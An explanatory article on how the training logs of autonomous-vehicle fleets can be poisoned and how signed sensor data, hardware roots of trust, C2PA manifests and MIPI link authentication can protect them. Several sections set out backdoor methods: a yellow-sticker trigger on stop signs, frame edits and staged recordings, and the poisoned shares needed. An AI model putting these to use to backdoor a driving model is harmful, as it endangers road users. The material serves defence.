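# Signed sensor data, trusted hardware and provenance tracking for fleet training logs

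## Fleet training logs and the points where they can be altered

Cars with driver assistance, robotaxis and working robots record data from their cameras, radar and other sensors. These recordings, together with driving data (speed, steering angle, braking, position), make up the fleet log. Makers and operators upload part of the recordings and train the next version of the control software on them. Anyone who can alter the log therefore has some influence over a machine that will later drive on public roads.

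A camera can digitally sign its recordings as it makes them. Hardware in the car can issue a signed statement of what software the car's computer is running. Linked records on the operator's servers can connect a trained model to the recordings it was trained on and the vehicles that made them. These protections all provide provenance, which is evidence about where data came from and what has happened to it since.

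One example is a 20-second video clip from the front camera of one car in a fleet of 10,000. At 30 frames a second, it contains 600 images. It shows a junction with a stop sign, where the car slows, stops at the line and drives on.

### How a fleet learns from its own recordings

The sensors produce far more data than anyone wants to upload, so software in the car selects what to send. *System and Method for Obtaining Training Data* (Karpathy, 2025), a Tesla patent, describes one way to do this. Engineers who want more examples of some scene, say tunnel exits, train a small "trigger classifier" on perhaps a hundred or a thousand images and send it to the cars over the air. In each car, the classifier takes intermediate output from the driving network already running there and scores how likely the image is to show a tunnel exit. When the score passes a threshold, the car keeps the images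 and sends them to a server over Wi-Fi or a mobile network, along with details such as location, time of day, vehicle model, speed and steering. People review and annotate the material, engineers train a new model on the enlarged dataset, and the cars download the new model. The patent also allows a limit on collection, such as one sample every 30 minutes.

A patent describes possible designs and doesn't show that Tesla's cars work this way today. But in 2025 Tesla was recruiting staff to label images and video straight from its vehicle fleet and from data collectors for Optimus, its humanoid robot.

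BMW's *Data protection notice on the collection of video data* describes a simpler rule for choosing what to save. From April 2026, beginning in Germany, certain new models save up to 120 seconds of video, with the driver's consent, when there is an event such as an emergency-brake warning or an obstacle on the road. The car masks faces and number plates as far as it can, encrypts the clip and uploads it. Volkswagen Group's *Learning from data* lists similar triggers, including manual full braking and sudden evasive manoeuvres. An ordinary stop at a stop sign would set off none of these triggers, so we assume that the operator in the example has sent out a classifier for stop signs at junctions.

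Waymo, the robotaxi company, relies on a model for much of its selection of training logs. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a "Critic" that goes through driving logs and flags poor driving. Waymo then generates better behaviour for the same events, trains on it, tests the result in a simulator and releases it to the cars. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) calls this kind of cycle a data flywheel and puts its scale by early 2026 at over 9 billion miles of supervised driving for Tesla and over 100 million autonomous miles for Waymo. In the typical pipeline it describes, models also draw the boxes around cars, lanes and signs. Nobody will watch all that footage, so an odd clip has a fair chance of reaching training without a person having looked at it.

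### What poisoning does, and how much of it an attacker needs

Data poisoning means adding or altering training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) sorts the attacks by aim. An indiscriminate attack lowers the model's overall accuracy, which the operator's tests would probably catch. A targeted attack makes the model misread one chosen input, such as the stop sign at a particular junction, without affecting its general accuracy. A backdoor attack trains the model to misbehave whenever a trigger appears. The paper's example comes from Gu and colleagues, who built traffic-sign classifiers that mistook a stop sign for a speed limit sign if it carried a yellow sticker.

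*Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a survey of attacks, puts the attacker's problem in a formula. The clean dataset D becomes D′ = D ∪ Δ, where Δ is the set of injected, altered or mislabelled samples and |Δ| ≤ ε caps its size. The attacker wants the largest possible error on the chosen inputs while D′ stays statistically close enough to D to pass the operator's checks. (The formula only adds samples. The survey counts deletion as poisoning too, and an attacker who suppressed every clip of a proper stop would be poisoning the dataset that way.)

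Whether one car out of 10,000 matters depends on how large Δ has to be. *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (2025) planted backdoors in driving agents that learn from stored data, with the movements of other vehicles as the trigger, and tested poisoned shares of 10% to 40%. If every car contributes equally, 10% means a thousand cars. Far fewer cars could be enough if the fleet collects clips only when certain conditions are met. If the operator wants a rare scene and ends up with 500 clips of it, 10% is 50 clips, which one car uploading a clip every half hour could supply in 25 hours of driving. The 10% figure is not a minimum either. *Poisoning the Pixels* (2026), which attacks models that divide an image into road, car, pedestrian and so on, assumes an attacker who can alter only a small proportion of the images and labels.

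### Where an attacker can reach the clip

The first point where a training log can be altered is the scene the car records. Anyone who can walk up to a junction can put a sticker on a road sign, park a van in front of it or stand a false sign beside it. This takes no technical skill and no access to the fleet's cars.

The sensor is the next point where the data can be altered. A bystander can shine a light or laser at the camera so that it measures something that isn't there. The car's owner can point the camera at a screen or swap it for a device that imitates a camera. The camera's supplier could ship it with altered firmware, which would affect every car with that part.

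A cable carries images from the camera to the vehicle's computer. Someone who fits a small device into that link can feed in footage from another day or town that the car's sensors never recorded. This requires physical access to the vehicle, which in practice limits it to the owner, a mechanic or a thief.

The vehicle's computer is a much better target, because it handles every clip before upload. Whoever controls it can alter the frames, falsify the speed and position, or choose which clips leave the car. Tencent Keen Security Lab's *How we Remotely Compromised the Gateway, BCM, and Autopilot ECUs*, a 2018 conference talk, described a remote break-in to several computers in Tesla cars, including the one that runs Autopilot, Tesla's driving assistant. The software has changed many times since. Owners have a more direct route, because they have physical access to the computer. *Back in the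 Driver's Seat*, a 2023 talk at the Chaos Computer Club's congress, showed how researchers with the board in front of them took full control of the Autopilot computer.

Clips then stay in the car's storage until a connection is available. BMW encrypts them there, which keeps a thief from watching the video but does not by itself stop someone from deleting a clip or replacing it with an older one.

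During the upload, an intruder on the network path could try to intercept and change the data. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* lists this attack among the ways to poison a dataset. An attacker could also connect to the server directly, if they can impersonate a car. The researchers at the CCC congress extracted, among other things, the key that their Autopilot computer uses to identify itself to Tesla's servers. They wanted access to the car's data and did not claim to have uploaded anything false, but anyone with a copy of the key could presumably impersonate that car.

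Once the clip is in the dataset, employees, labelling contractors and partner companies can reach it. They can corrupt it without touching the video by changing the label from "stop sign" to "speed limit". The camera's signature over the frames would still be valid, because the label did not exist when the camera signed. Bad data can also come from outside the fleet. *BadDepth* (2025) considers an attacker who publishes a poisoned driving dataset online and waits for a developer to download it. A model trained on that dataset to estimate distances from a single camera misses a vehicle ahead if that vehicle carries the trigger.

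Training is the last point where the logs can be altered, mostly by insiders. Rogelberg (2024) reported in *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’* that ByteDance had dismissed an intern for allegedly disrupting its model training. TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024) reports that the company then sued for 8 million yuan, alleging two months of code tampering over a grievance about resources. According to Marketing-Interactive, the former intern denied wrongdoing and blamed another intern. ByteDance called the damage figures circulating online seriously exaggerated. The allegation concerns code, not data, but a person with that sort of access could as easily change which clips are used in a training run. Cinà and colleagues recommend the ordinary remedies of giving few people permission to modify training data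 and recording who changed what.

The attackers differ a good deal in how much of the fleet's data they can touch:

| Attacker | Points within reach | Share of the fleet's data |
|---|---|---|
| Bystander | Scene; sensor, from outside the car | Every car that passes one place |
| Vehicle's owner | Scene, sensor, link, vehicle computer, storage, upload | One car, or as many as the owner can get hold of |
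| Supplier | Sensor, vehicle computer, labels, outside datasets | Every car with the part, or every clip the supplier handles |
| Remote intruder | Vehicle computer, storage, upload; the operator's servers after a break-in | Possibly all 10,000 cars, if they share the flaw |
| Insider at the operator | Dataset, training | Everything |

In its glossary, the US standards institute NIST defines *training data control* as an attacker's control over some or all of a model's training data. In a fleet, "some" can mean anything from one clip to nearly the whole set.

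### Two ways to corrupt the same clip

Suppose the attacker wants the yellow-sticker backdoor: cars should stop at stop signs, except at those with a yellow square on them.

The attacker can take the clip from the car or the server, paste a yellow square onto the sign in each frame where it is visible, change the label to "speed limit" and put the clip back. Subtler edits can leave most of a recording unchanged. *BadDreamer* (2026) attacks models that predict the next frames of a driving video. It pastes an oncoming delivery rider into four frames and leaves the next four, which show an empty road, unchanged. A model trained on enough such pairs learns to predict that the rider will vanish. *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies* (Kalra et al., 2025) shows that minimal edits to demonstrations can also plant backdoors in robot control policies that learn by copying them.

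The other way is to stage the scene at the junction. The attacker sticks a real yellow square on the real stop sign and records the clip from a fleet car, so the file is entirely genuine. An honest labeller will still write "stop sign", but the attack of Gu and colleagues needs the wrong label, so the attacker also drives past the sign without stopping. In a system that learns from human drivers, the driver's actions serve as the label. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (2026) recommends collecting this kind of data on human decisions, around emergency braking, sharp turns and close encounters.

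How well this would work is uncertain. *BadDreamer* and Kalra et al. edited datasets in their experiments, and the staged junction is an extrapolation from those. Success should also depend on the training loop. A system like Waymo's, which looks for bad driving and replaces it before training, should catch a car that runs a stop sign, but a system that copies its drivers more directly has fewer ways to catch it.

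### Hashes, keys and certificates

Standard cryptographic tools can detect a replaced clip, and each adds a protection that the previous one lacks.

A hash is a short, fixed-length value computed from data, and it changes if any bit of the data changes. If the operator has the clip's hash from the time of recording, computing it again later will reveal a change to even one pixel in the 600 frames. But computing a hash requires no secret, so an attacker who can replace both the clip and the stored hash will not be detected.

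A message authentication code (MAC) closes that gap with a secret key. NIST's *message authentication code (MAC)* entry defines it as a checksum, made with a symmetric key, that detects accidental and intentional changes. A symmetric key both makes the checksum, or tag, and verifies it. The car's computer could verify the camera's tag on a clip, but it could also have made that tag itself, so the tag is evidence only to those who hold the key and trust each other with it.

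With a digital signature, a private key makes the tag and anyone can check it with the matching public key. If the private key never leaves the camera, a partner company that receives the clip two years later can confirm that this camera signed it and that nobody has changed it since.

The partner still has to know whose public key it is. A certificate is a statement, signed by some authority, that a given public key belongs to a given device. It ties the signature on the clip to a particular device, such as the front camera of car number 4,217, rather than to a key that an attacker generated.

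Somebody has to vouch for the authority as well, and this chain ends at the root of trust, the hardware and keys that everyone has to assume are correct because nothing else checks them. If an attacker has copied the private key out of the camera, a forged clip signed with it will pass verification.

*Glitching AP4*, by Kühnapfel, Werling and colleagues, describes such a chain in a real car. On a recent Tesla Autopilot board, code built into the chip compares a root certificate with a stored hash. The root certificate verifies an issuing authority, the authority verifies a firmware-signing key, and that key verifies the first software the chip loads. The researchers bypassed the hash comparison by briefly disturbing the chip's power supply, and every later check then passed with their own certificate as the root. They could extract the key for communicating with Tesla's servers, though the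 chip's deepest keys seemed safe.

### Three questions about a recording

An engineer deciding whether to train on the clip can ask who recorded it, whether it has changed, and whether what it shows is true to ordinary life.

Signatures and certificates help establish who recorded the clip and whether it has changed. They reveal the pasted sticker if the camera signed the frames before the attacker altered them. The clip of the staged junction passes both checks, and only evidence from outside the file, such as what other cars recorded at the same place, can help with the third question.

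Ordinary privacy measures make even the two easier questions harder to answer. BMW's cars mask faces and number plates before upload, so a clip with masked frames cannot match a hash of the camera's original output. Any check has to distinguish this legitimate edit from tampering such as a pasted sticker. BMW also deletes the vehicle identification number from its servers shortly after the upload so that nobody can trace a recording to a particular car. The server can still verify the sender when a clip arrives, but if the clip is exposed as a fake a month later, an engineer would have no vehicle number with which to look up what else that car had sent.

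## Signing camera frames inside the sensor

The idea of a camera that signs its own pictures dates from 1993, when Gary Friedman, an engineer at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, proposed a "trustworthy digital camera" with a private key inside it. Canon and Nikon later built image authentication into some of their cameras. As Jang recounts in *Signing Right Away* (2025), both schemes failed when the security firm ElcomSoft extracted the signing keys from the cameras' firmware, Canon's in 2010 and Nikon's in 2011.

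Newer designs therefore keep the key in hardware that the camera's ordinary software cannot read. The main example is Apple Reference Image, an optional camera mode introduced with the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max in September 2026. It shows that a manufacturer can build a signing key into a mass-produced image sensor, but because it is a phone feature, it is not evidence that any vehicle does the same.

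Apple (2026) described the design in a post on its security blog. Engadget's *Here's how the iPhone 18 Pro's Apple Reference Image tech works* and Husain and Nguyen's *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox* (2026) also describe it, but both rely on Apple's account and so do not independently confirm it.

### Making and certifying the key

The sensor generates its own key pair in the factory, and according to Apple the private key never leaves it. The sensor signs with ECDSA P-256, a common signature algorithm that uses points on an elliptic curve. The private key is a secret 256-bit number d, and the public key is the point Q = dG, where G is a fixed public point. Computing Q from d is quick, but nobody knows a practical way to recover d from Q with today's computers.

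To sign a frame, the sensor hashes the data to a number z, picks a fresh secret number k and computes two values:

r = the x-coordinate of kG, modulo n

s = k⁻¹(z + rd), modulo n

Here n is a constant of the curve, the number of distinct points that multiples of G can reach. The signature is the pair (r, s), which is 64 bytes long regardless of the frame's size. Anyone with the frame, the signature and Q can compute the point (z/s)G + (r/s)Q and compare its x-coordinate with r. For a genuine signature this point is kG, because (z + rd)/s = k, so the two values match. If someone changes a pixel, z changes and the check fails.

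The number k needs as much protection as d. If a sensor used the same k for two different frames, anyone holding both signatures could solve the two equations for d and forge a signature on any frame. A phone in this mode signs an occasional photograph, while a car camera signing every frame would make 30 signatures a second for years, so a weak source of random numbers would have many more chances to repeat a value of k.

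At the factory, Apple reads out the sensor's public key and certifies it, so everyone has to trust Apple not to certify keys that don't belong to a sensor.

Ahmed-Rengers (2019) discusses this problem at length in describing *FrameProv*, a prototype for authenticating news video. In that design, an issuer makes the key and loads it into the camera, so users must also trust the issuer to delete its copy. A sensor that generates its own key avoids the risk of a leftover copy. Ahmed-Rengers suggests publishing every public key with its creation date and owner to guard against invented cameras. A fleet operator could keep a similar record privately. It knows how many cars it has built, so a 10,001st front camera in a fleet of 10,000 would stand out.

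The phone has another key in its Secure Enclave, a security processor separate from the one that runs the operating system. Apple records each pairing of sensor and Secure Enclave in a signed document called the device manifest. Without this pairing, someone could take a genuine sensor out of a phone, wire it to their own equipment and pass off the results as ordinary photographs.

A carmaker that copied the idea would need a way to update the pairing, because workshops replace cameras after collisions. Anyone who could impersonate a workshop could then use that update to pair a camera of their choice with the car.

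### What the two signatures cover

When the user selects the mode, the sensor goes through a secure boot, a start-up in which the hardware checks the software before running it. It then signs the pixel data immediately after capture, and its own firmware can no longer change them. Husain and Nguyen write the two signatures, in simplified form, as

σ_S = Sign_S(R ∥ h)

σ_E = Sign_E(H(σ_S) ∥ M)

R is the array of raw pixel values, and h is a digest of time and device information. The sign ∥ denotes concatenation, and H is a hash. M holds camera metadata, some of which comes from outside the sensor, such as the focal length and the digital zoom limits. The sensor makes σ_S, and the Secure Enclave makes σ_E.

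The Secure Enclave signs a hash of the sensor's signature along with the metadata, so nobody can move the metadata from one photograph to another. In a car, the metadata could include the speed, steering angle and position. An attacker then couldn't attach the speed record of a car that drove straight through a junction to footage of a car that stopped properly.

However, the guarantee for M is weaker than the one for R. A security processor that signs "speed: 0 km/h" gets that value from another part of the car, so the signed value is only as reliable as that part.

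### Proving when a picture was taken

A valid signature does not prove when a frame was captured. Footage of a junction recorded and signed last winter would still verify this week. A signed timestamp is not reliable proof either, because cameras usually take the time from their own clock, which the owner can set.

Apple uses time tokens instead, which are signed statements of the current time from its own server. The phone requests one at regular intervals, on average every 15 minutes worldwide, and keeps the latest. When the user takes a photograph, that token goes into the signed record. Since nobody can include a token before the server has issued it, the picture must be more recent than the token. After the capture the phone requests another token, which gives the latest possible time. (For this to work, the later token presumably has to cover a digest of the capture. Otherwise a phone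 could save one up.)

The window grows when the phone is offline. If a phone last connected at 9:00, took the picture at 11:00 and reconnected at 18:00, the picture can be dated only to between 9:00 and 18:00. Engadget reports that if the earlier token fails its check, Apple uses 31 March 2026 as the start of the window, since the feature did not exist before then. If the later token is missing, the window ends at the time of processing in the cloud.

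Ahmed-Rengers proposed a similar pair of bounds seven years earlier, using a public blockchain as the clock. The camera would put the hash of the newest block into the first frame, and its owner would publish the hash of the finished recording in a later block.

For a fleet, even a window of several hours would be useful. If someone swaps the clip of the stop sign for a signed clip that the same car recorded last month, the replacement will have last month's time bounds, and the server can compare them with the time of the trip the clip is supposed to belong to.

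### Raw pixels and finished pictures

The sensor signs raw pixel values, which need processing to become a usable picture. In an ordinary colour sensor, each pixel sits behind a red, green or blue filter and measures only that colour. Demosaicing estimates the two missing colours from the neighbouring pixels. Further steps correct the darkening that the lens causes towards the edges of the picture, adjust the tones and compress the result. Together, these steps change almost every value, so a signature over the raw pixels no longer matches the finished picture.

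Signing at the end solves the mismatch but leaves every earlier step unprotected. An attacker who controls the phone's operating system, or who feeds false pixels into the connection from the sensor, can change the picture before the device signs it.

Apple signs the raw pixels and then finishes the picture off the phone. The phone uploads the raw pixels, both signatures, the device manifest, a record of the secure boot, the time tokens and the metadata to Private Cloud Compute. These servers prove to the phone which software they are running before it sends them anything. The server checks both signatures, confirms that the sensor and Secure Enclave belong together, and verifies the time tokens. It then computes J = Develop(R; C), where J is the finished picture and C is a processing configuration that outsiders can inspect. After checking that nobody has revoked the image or the sensor,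 Apple adds a final hybrid signature to the finished JPEG, meant to withstand quantum computers as well.

The result looks duller than the phone's normal photograph because the server does only basic processing. The user can compare the two and see whether the normal version shows something the sensor never recorded.

Jang's Signing Right Away keeps this work on the device. The sensor and the main processor first authenticate each other, and the sensor then sends encrypted pixels, with a MAC and a running number on each frame. A trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of the processor that the main operating system cannot access, decrypts the pixels, turns them into a picture and signs it, so ordinary software cannot alter the picture before it is signed. Jang has not built the whole system. His early prototype, which used a small Sony sensor and a Raspberry Pi, tested only the link from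 the sensor. He plans to add the TEE at a later stage.

FrameProv instead lets people edit the video after the camera signs the raw frames. The editor publishes a signed list of changes, such as "delete frames 1250 to 1500" or "compress with H.264". A viewer can check the published video by downloading the raw frames, repeating the listed edits and comparing the hash of the result with the hash of the published video. So far, the list can describe only operations that remove or transform material, such as cuts, filters and compression, and not the addition of captions or graphics.

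Which of these designs would suit a car depends largely on data volume. At 8 megapixels and 12 bits per pixel, one frame is 12 megabytes, and the 20-second clip from the front camera is 7.2 gigabytes before compression. Few operators would want to send that much over a mobile network for every stop sign. The car therefore has to process and compress the clip on board, which favors Jang's design over Apple's.

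The same protected environment could also mask faces and number plates before signing, so a clip with BMW-style masking would still arrive with a valid signature. An operator might occasionally fetch the raw frames of a randomly chosen clip over Wi-Fi and repeat the processing itself, as a FrameProv viewer would.

Finishing the image processing in the car also makes tampering easier. Unlike Apple's servers, which stand in guarded buildings, a car's computer belongs to someone who may have a workshop and plenty of time. The researchers who broke into the Tesla Autopilot board had this kind of access.

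### Withdrawing trust from a sensor

Apple also plans for an attacker who defeats these protections. Before the server signs a picture, a neural network checks the raw data for characteristics expected of Apple's sensors. The server records a confidence score for the picture and updates a running score for the sensor that made it. A thief with a copied private key would therefore also have to produce pixels that look like the output of that model of sensor. The score is statistical and will sometimes rate a fake picture too high or a real one too low, so it supplements the signature check but could not replace it.

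If a sensor produces fakes, Apple can revoke a single picture or everything from that sensor. To do this, it must know which pictures came from which sensor, but it also promises photographers that no outsider can tell whether two pictures came from the same phone. To reconcile these, according to Engadget, Apple keeps a private record linking sensors to images, and the service that holds the record has no access to the images.

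A similar split could help a company like BMW, which cannot easily find a car's other clips once it has deleted the vehicle number. A separate service could store only sensor numbers and clip numbers. An engineer could use it to find which clips to withdraw without learning whose car recorded them, and its staff would never see the video. However, these records would still link clips to a vehicle, which a company that deletes identifiers on principle may not want.

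### C2PA manifests and Apple's criticism of them

Most other camera makers instead follow a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies, for attaching a signed manifest to a picture. The manifest contains a hash of the picture and records which device made it, when, and with what settings. Compatible editing programs add their own entries, so a news desk that crops a photograph leaves a record of the crop.

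Canon (2026) began rolling out a C2PA system for news organisations in May for two of its cameras, the EOS R1 and EOS R5 Mark II. According to Canon, Reuters tested both and found that they reliably produced authenticated provenance data. DOCMA's *Canon führt Authentizitätssystem für Pressefotografen ein* notes that stripping out the metadata, or editing the file in a program that does not support the standard, breaks the provenance chain.

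Apple's post raises several objections to this approach. C2PA systems attach the provenance data after capture, so an attacker who reaches the pixels first can get a false picture certified. A compromise later in the editing chain also undermines the result, and a viewer cannot detect it. The timestamp comes from the device's operating system. The manifest can also tie a picture to a known device or person, which may endanger a photographer working in a hostile country.

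The complaint about time has support from within the industry. Canon notes in a footnote to its release that the date comes from the camera's internal clock and may not match the actual time of capture. Canon's system then adds a timestamp from an outside authority, which proves that the picture existed by a certain moment but doesn't set an earliest date. Camera Bits, which makes software for press photographers and is adding C2PA support to it, said in February 2026 that most cameras that sign with C2PA lack trusted timestamps. It called these timestamps crucial, according to PetaPixel's *Photo Mechanic to Support C2PA, Giving Photographers Proof of Authorship* (2026).

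The complaint about late signing applies less clearly to the standard itself. Sony says in *Camera Authenticity Solution* that its cameras apply their C2PA signature at the moment of capture. Both companies can be right, because a signature that a camera adds a fraction of a second after the exposure is immediate for a photographer but late for anyone worried about tampering on the wire between sensor and processor.

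A year before Apple, Jang made much the same objection, writing that C2PA software on an unprotected device can only certify that a certain program received certain pixels. He proposed keeping the C2PA format, moving the signing into protected hardware, and adding manifest entries that describe how the pixels reached the signing step. C2PA specifies the format of the record, and a careful manufacturer can fill it in from a well-protected camera. Apple's criticism therefore applies most strongly to particular products.

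InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) reports that developers on Hacker News and Reddit objected to Apple's design because a genuine sensor would sign a photograph of a screen like any other scene, and because the promise of anonymity depends on Apple's cloud. Husain and Nguyen expand on the second objection. The server needs the raw pixels to develop them, and they built a small model of such a service in which an approved program secretly kept enough information to reconstruct a reduced copy of each photograph.

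A fleet operator already receives all the video and is the main party that needs to trust it, so dependence on one company's servers is less of a concern in a fleet. Fleets have a greater need to record legitimate edits, because training clips are masked, trimmed, compressed and labelled. Apple's reference image is a single fixed picture with no record of changes after development, so something like a C2PA manifest would suit an operator better for those later steps.

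### The Nikon Z6 III signs a picture it did not take

Nikon first offered C2PA signing on 27 August 2025, in firmware 2.00 for its Z6 III camera. The photographer imports a certificate into the camera, which then signs its pictures. Within days Adam Horshack, a photographer with two of these cameras, found a way around the signing.

The fault lay in a mode that merges several exposures into one photograph. PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* reports that the mode accepted an image from another camera without active signing, and the Z6 III signed the merged picture as its own. A public verification tool accepted the signature. Horshack later got the camera to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an aeroplane. He did this without extracting a key or breaking the cryptography, because the camera signed whatever picture reached the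 signing step without checking that its own sensor had produced all of it.

Nikon suspended the service on 5 September, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Suspends C2PA Functionality on the Z6 III Due to Authentication Issue* (2025), and later that month revoked every certificate it had issued. Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* reports that Nikon told customers their existing credentials could no longer serve as proof of provenance, so genuine photographs lost their proof as well as fake ones.

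PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* explains that a camera kept its certificate, and could go on signing, until its owner next connected it to Nikon's cloud service. The available verification tools could check whether a certificate had been revoked but did not do so by default, so they continued to accept Horshack's pictures. When he turned the check on, the tools correctly rejected the pictures. He asked the developers of one widely used tool to make the check the default.

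The service still appears to be suspended. Nikon promised to announce its return, but What Digital Camera's *Nikon Z6 lll gets shooting boost* lists only autofocus, exposure and remote control changes for the later firmware 2.01. DOCMA, writing about Canon's launch in 2026, described Nikon as still working on functions of this kind. Neither article explicitly states that the service remains closed.

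A car could have the same weakness. Engineers often test driving software by replaying recorded journeys through it. If a production car kept this replay function and signed its clips after the point where replayed video enters, it would certify old or invented footage as new. Signing in the sensor avoids this, since replayed video never passes through the sensor. The lesson about revocation applies even more directly, and the operator's servers should refuse clips from revoked keys by default.

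### Protecting a video and not just its frames

Apple's mode produces still photographs, and the Sony service does not support video either. An attacker can falsify a video, unlike a still photograph, by deleting frames. In the clip of the junction, the car stands at the line for perhaps three seconds, which is 90 frames. If the camera signs every frame separately, deleting those 90 frames makes the car appear to slow down and drive on without stopping, and the remaining 510 signatures are still valid.

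A frame number inside the signed data would reveal the gap. FrameProv instead links the frames in a hash chain. A small security chip beside the sensor first creates an opening frame with details of the camera, a time and a sequence number. It hashes this frame and writes the hash into a row of pixels at the top of the first real frame, then hashes that frame and writes the result into the next, and so on. When the recording stops, the chip signs the last hash together with the number of frames and the frame rate. Each hash depends on everything before it, so this one signature protects the whole clip. Removing, swapping or altering a frame breaks the chain at that point.

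The chip signs only at the end of a recording, which is a drawback in a car. If a collision cuts the power before then, the clip the operator most wants is left unsigned. Signing the chain once a second would leave only about the last second unsigned. FrameProv already allows the final frame to carry signatures over several earlier points, so a shorter piece of the recording can be verified on its own.

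Ahmed-Rengers also assumes that nobody can insert anything between the sensor and the chip without visibly damaging the package around them. That is reasonable for a news camera, which an expert can examine if someone disputes the footage. Visible damage offers little protection in a fleet of 10,000 cars, because nobody will open them all to inspect the seals on their cameras.

### What signing would cost in a car

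The signatures take up almost no space. A car with 11 cameras running at 30 frames a second produces 330 frames a second, and at 64 bytes per signature that adds about 21 kilobytes a second. A single 8-megapixel, 12-bit camera at the same frame rate produces about 2.9 gigabits of raw data a second, roughly 17,000 times as much as the signatures for all 11 cameras. Signing once per camera per second over a hash chain would reduce the signatures to 704 bytes a second.

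The computing is a bigger burden. The sensor has to hash each frame before signing it, and at this resolution that means hashing 360 megabytes a second inside a small component that already gets warm. Jang's prototype used a field-programmable gate array, a chip that engineers can reconfigure for a task, to compute an integrity tag for each frame of 1920 by 1232 pixels. Each frame took about ten million clock cycles, so 30 frames a second would require a clock of at least 300 megahertz, faster than the design could run on that chip. If the work grows in proportion to the number of pixels, an 8-megapixel camera would need about 1 gigahertz.

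Jang concluded that the job requires dedicated cryptographic circuits, which many phone processors already contain. His figure is for one slow design, and purpose-built circuits process many more bits per cycle. The prototype is therefore a reason to plan for extra hardware in the camera, but it doesn't prove that the task is infeasible.

Apple's sensor signs single photographs at the user's request, so it does not settle the question. It also restarts to enter the signing mode. A car's front camera could not restart on the road, so it would have to run in that mode from the moment the car starts. Apple also controls the sensor, the phone and the servers, whereas a carmaker that buys its cameras from several suppliers would need them all to build in a key and agree on how to certify it.

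The camera can instead use a MAC, which takes less computation than a public-key signature. The car's computer checks the MAC as each frame arrives. The MIPI Alliance, an industry body that sets standards for connecting cameras to processors, uses this approach for vehicles in its camera security framework.

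## Authenticating camera and lidar data on its way to the vehicle computer

Car cameras usually send their images over CSI-2, an interface that the MIPI Alliance first developed for phones. In its basic form, CSI-2 carries pixels with no encryption or authentication. Jang points out that anyone can buy an adapter that turns an HDMI signal, such as a laptop's output, into a valid CSI-2 signal. With that adapter in place of the front camera, an attacker could feed false footage into the link. (Car cameras usually connect through bridge chips, so the attacker would have to match those too.)

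An earlier safety extension doesn't prevent this. Image Sensors World's *MIPI CSE Adds Functional Safety to Automotive Image Sensor Interface* (2021) lists a 32-bit checksum that detects transmission errors and counters that detect lost, repeated or stuck frames. These functions can detect a faulty cable, but the checksum involves no secret, so an attacker's device can compute the correct one for a false frame.

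Carmakers also have a legal reason to protect sensor data better. By July 2024, UN Regulation No. 155 on vehicle cybersecurity was binding for road vehicles sold in 64 countries. Hawkes and Wietfeldt (2024) note in *Camera Security Framework Addresses Regulatory Requirements* that the regulation's list of vulnerabilities includes unauthorized replacement sensors, hardware spliced into a link and manipulated sensor data. They chair the MIPI working group that wrote the industry's response, the MIPI Camera Security Framework.

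### How the camera and the computer set up a protected link

When the car starts, its computer first checks that it is connected to a genuine camera. It uses the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), which the industry body DMTF designed for components inside computer systems. In the certificate-based version, the camera presents its certificate and uses its private key to sign a fresh random number from the computer. The number is new each time, so a recording of an earlier answer fails. MIPI Alliance's *Introducing the MIPI Security Framework* also allows a secret key shared in advance instead of certificates, and the camera can check the computer's identity. Hawkes and Wietfeldt recommend authenticating the bridge chips too.

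The two sides then agree on session keys, which are temporary secret keys for this connection. In the usual method, the camera picks a secret number a and sends aG, and the computer picks a secret number b and sends bG, where G is a fixed public point, as in ECDSA. Both can compute abG and derive the same keys from it, but someone listening on the cable cannot. The camera's signature covers this exchange, so a device in the middle can't substitute its own values.

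From then on, the camera attaches a MAC to its data. In simplified form, the tag is

t = MAC_K(c ∥ F)

where K is the session key, c is a counter and F is the frame. The computer calculates the tag again and compares, and the counter exposes an old frame that someone sends again.

The framework offers two ways to calculate the tag. AES-CMAC suits sensors with little spare hardware, typically below 2 gigabits a second. It works through 16-byte blocks in order, roughly as Cᵢ = E_K(Cᵢ₋₁ ⊕ Mᵢ), where E_K is encryption with the key, Mᵢ is the current block and ⊕ combines two blocks bit by bit. Each step has to wait for the one before. AES-GMAC instead calculates, apart from a block that encodes the length,

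T = E_K(N) ⊕ M₁Hᵐ ⊕ M₂Hᵐ⁻¹ ⊕ … ⊕ MₘH

where H is a secret value derived from the key and N is a number that must never repeat under that key. Hardware can work on many of these terms at once, which is probably why the framework assigns GMAC to faster sensors. An 8-megapixel front camera, at 2.9 gigabits a second, falls into that group.

Encryption is optional and available only with the GMAC option. It keeps the video private on the cable, but encryption alone would not protect the video from changes, because in AES-CTR, the mode MIPI uses, flipping one encrypted bit flips the same bit of the picture.

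Designers also choose where the tags go. One protocol adds a header and footer to each packet or frame, and a simpler one adds up to three extra packets per frame. More frequent tags let the computer detect altered data sooner and locate it more precisely.

A separate channel carries commands to the camera, such as its exposure setting. An attacker who can write to that channel could overexpose the picture until the stop sign is a white blur, and every frame would still have a valid tag. The MIPI Alliance's *Current Specifications* dates the specification for this channel to November 2025 and the other three to April and August 2024. Cameras built only to those three would need some other protection for their commands.

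According to MIPI Alliance's *What's New in MIPI Security*, only members can obtain the security specifications, which makes it harder for outside researchers to look for flaws. The alliance planned an optional "fast boot" mode for 2026 that would halve the number of handshake operations. Startup time matters in a car because the driver may want the reversing camera seconds after switching on.

### Protecting part of a frame

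Calculating tags takes power and produces heat inside the sensor. At 12 megabytes a frame and 30 frames a second, a front camera would have to process 22.5 million 16-byte blocks a second. Protecting only a tenth of each frame would reduce that to 2.25 million. MIPI's source-selective security lets the designer protect all, part or none of a frame, and change the setting from frame to frame.

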